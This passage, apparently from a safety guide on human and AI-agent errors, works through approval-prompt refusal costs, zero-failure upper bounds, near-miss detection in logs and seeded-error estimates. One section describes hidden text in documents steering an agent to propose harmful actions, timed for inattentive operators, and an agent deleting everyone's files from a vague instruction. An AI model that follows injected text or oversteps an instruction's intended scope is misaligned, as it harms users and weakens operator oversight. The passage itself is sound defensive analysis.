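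The team should also count how often operators refuse legitimate actions. Suppose operators refuse 80 per cent of wrong actions and 2 per cent of legitimate ones with one prompt, and 95 and 10 per cent with a more alarming prompt. In 100,000 prompts, of which 100 concern wrong actions, the more alarming prompt stops 15 more errors but causes 7,992 more needless refusals, about 533 for each extra error stopped. A team that counted only wrong actions would miss those refusals. They may be acceptable before dropping a production table, but if the same prompt appeared before an edit to a draft, operators would mostly learn to click through it.

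A test that finds no failures only puts a rough upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance is 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*, so this is the highest rate still reasonably compatible with the result.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate could still be about |
|---|---|
| 20 | 15% |
| 60 | 5% |
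| 300 | 1% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

A record with no slips would have to cover 30,000 instructions to support the slip rate in the worked estimate. The company's operators produce that many in 15 working days, but somebody would have to check the target of each one. The trials also have to be independent. Sixty trials with three operators give good evidence about those three but much weaker evidence about the other 47.

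Near misses are cheaper to collect because they are already in the logs. The hospital trials counted orders that a clinician withdrew and soon reissued for a different patient. An agent's harness could look for the same pattern with databases, folders or accounts:

```
near miss:  the operator stops or reverses an action on target X
            within 30 minutes of seeing its result,
       and  gives a similar instruction for target Y
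            within the next 10 minutes
```

The time limits are a starting point. Some reversals will be changes of plan, so the team should ask operators about a sample of the events. The pattern also misses errors that operators fix by hand without giving the agent a second instruction.

Near-miss counts leave out slips that nobody noticed, but seeded errors can help estimate how many there were. Suppose the company finds 120 candidates in a year and interviews confirm 90. In a separate trial, the agent finishes a clean-up on the wrong disposable database, and 60 per cent of operators notice and redo it within the time limits. Dividing 90 by 0.6 gives 150 slips a year, three times the number in the worked estimate. The 60 per cent is uncertain, and people may notice seeded errors more or less readily than their own, but it comes from the operators and screens in question.

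A drop in near misses after a redesign could mean that operators slip less or that they notice fewer of their slips. If they still catch as many seeded errors as before, they are more likely slipping less. Managers who reward a low near-miss count will make the measure unreliable, because operators can lower it by leaving errors uncorrected.

### Slips in combination with attackers and agents

A threat model with separate entries for attackers, agents and operators can miss harm that takes two of them to cause. NIST includes one such combination among its adversarial events, in which an attacker induces authorised users to inadvertently expose sensitive information. With an agent, the attacker may not need to interact with the user. Hidden text in a document can lead the agent to propose a harmful action, which the operator may then approve out of habit.

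The average catch rate is too optimistic for this entry. Slips happen at more or less random times, so the team might reasonably use the average for them, but an attacker who can influence the timing will prefer the moment when people are reading least. For an attack, the team should use the rate late in a session, which was about 5 per cent among Anthropic's testers, or assume that the prompt will fail and see what other safeguards remain, such as limits on scope, which don't weaken as the day goes on.

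An agent can also make a minor operator error worse. For example, an operator might tell it to delete old experiment files without saying whose. A colleague would probably ask, but an agent may assume the instruction covers everyone's files. If the threat model listed this failure separately under "operator" and "agent", the first entry would call for clearer instructions and the second for a more cautious model, and each entry's owner could reasonably expect the other to fix it. A joint entry needs a single owner and a safeguard that works whether the operator or the agent makes the mistake, such as a standing rule that limits deletions to the operator's own files.

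The team can test this combination without operators by giving the agent the same vague instruction many times on a disposable copy and counting how often it goes beyond what the writer meant. If that never happens in 100 runs, the true rate could still be about 3 per cent, and the result applies only to that wording and that version of the model.

Violations also combine with slips. An operator who switches off the prompts on Friday to meet a deadline may have judged the risk correctly for that task. On Monday, she has forgotten that the prompts are still off, and she names the wrong server. If the threat model lists the violation and the slip separately, it will assume the usual chance of detecting the slip and treat the missing prompts as a policy breach that causes no loss. To catch the combination, the team can review the entries again, assuming each safeguard is off in turn and starting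 with those that operators can switch off themselves.
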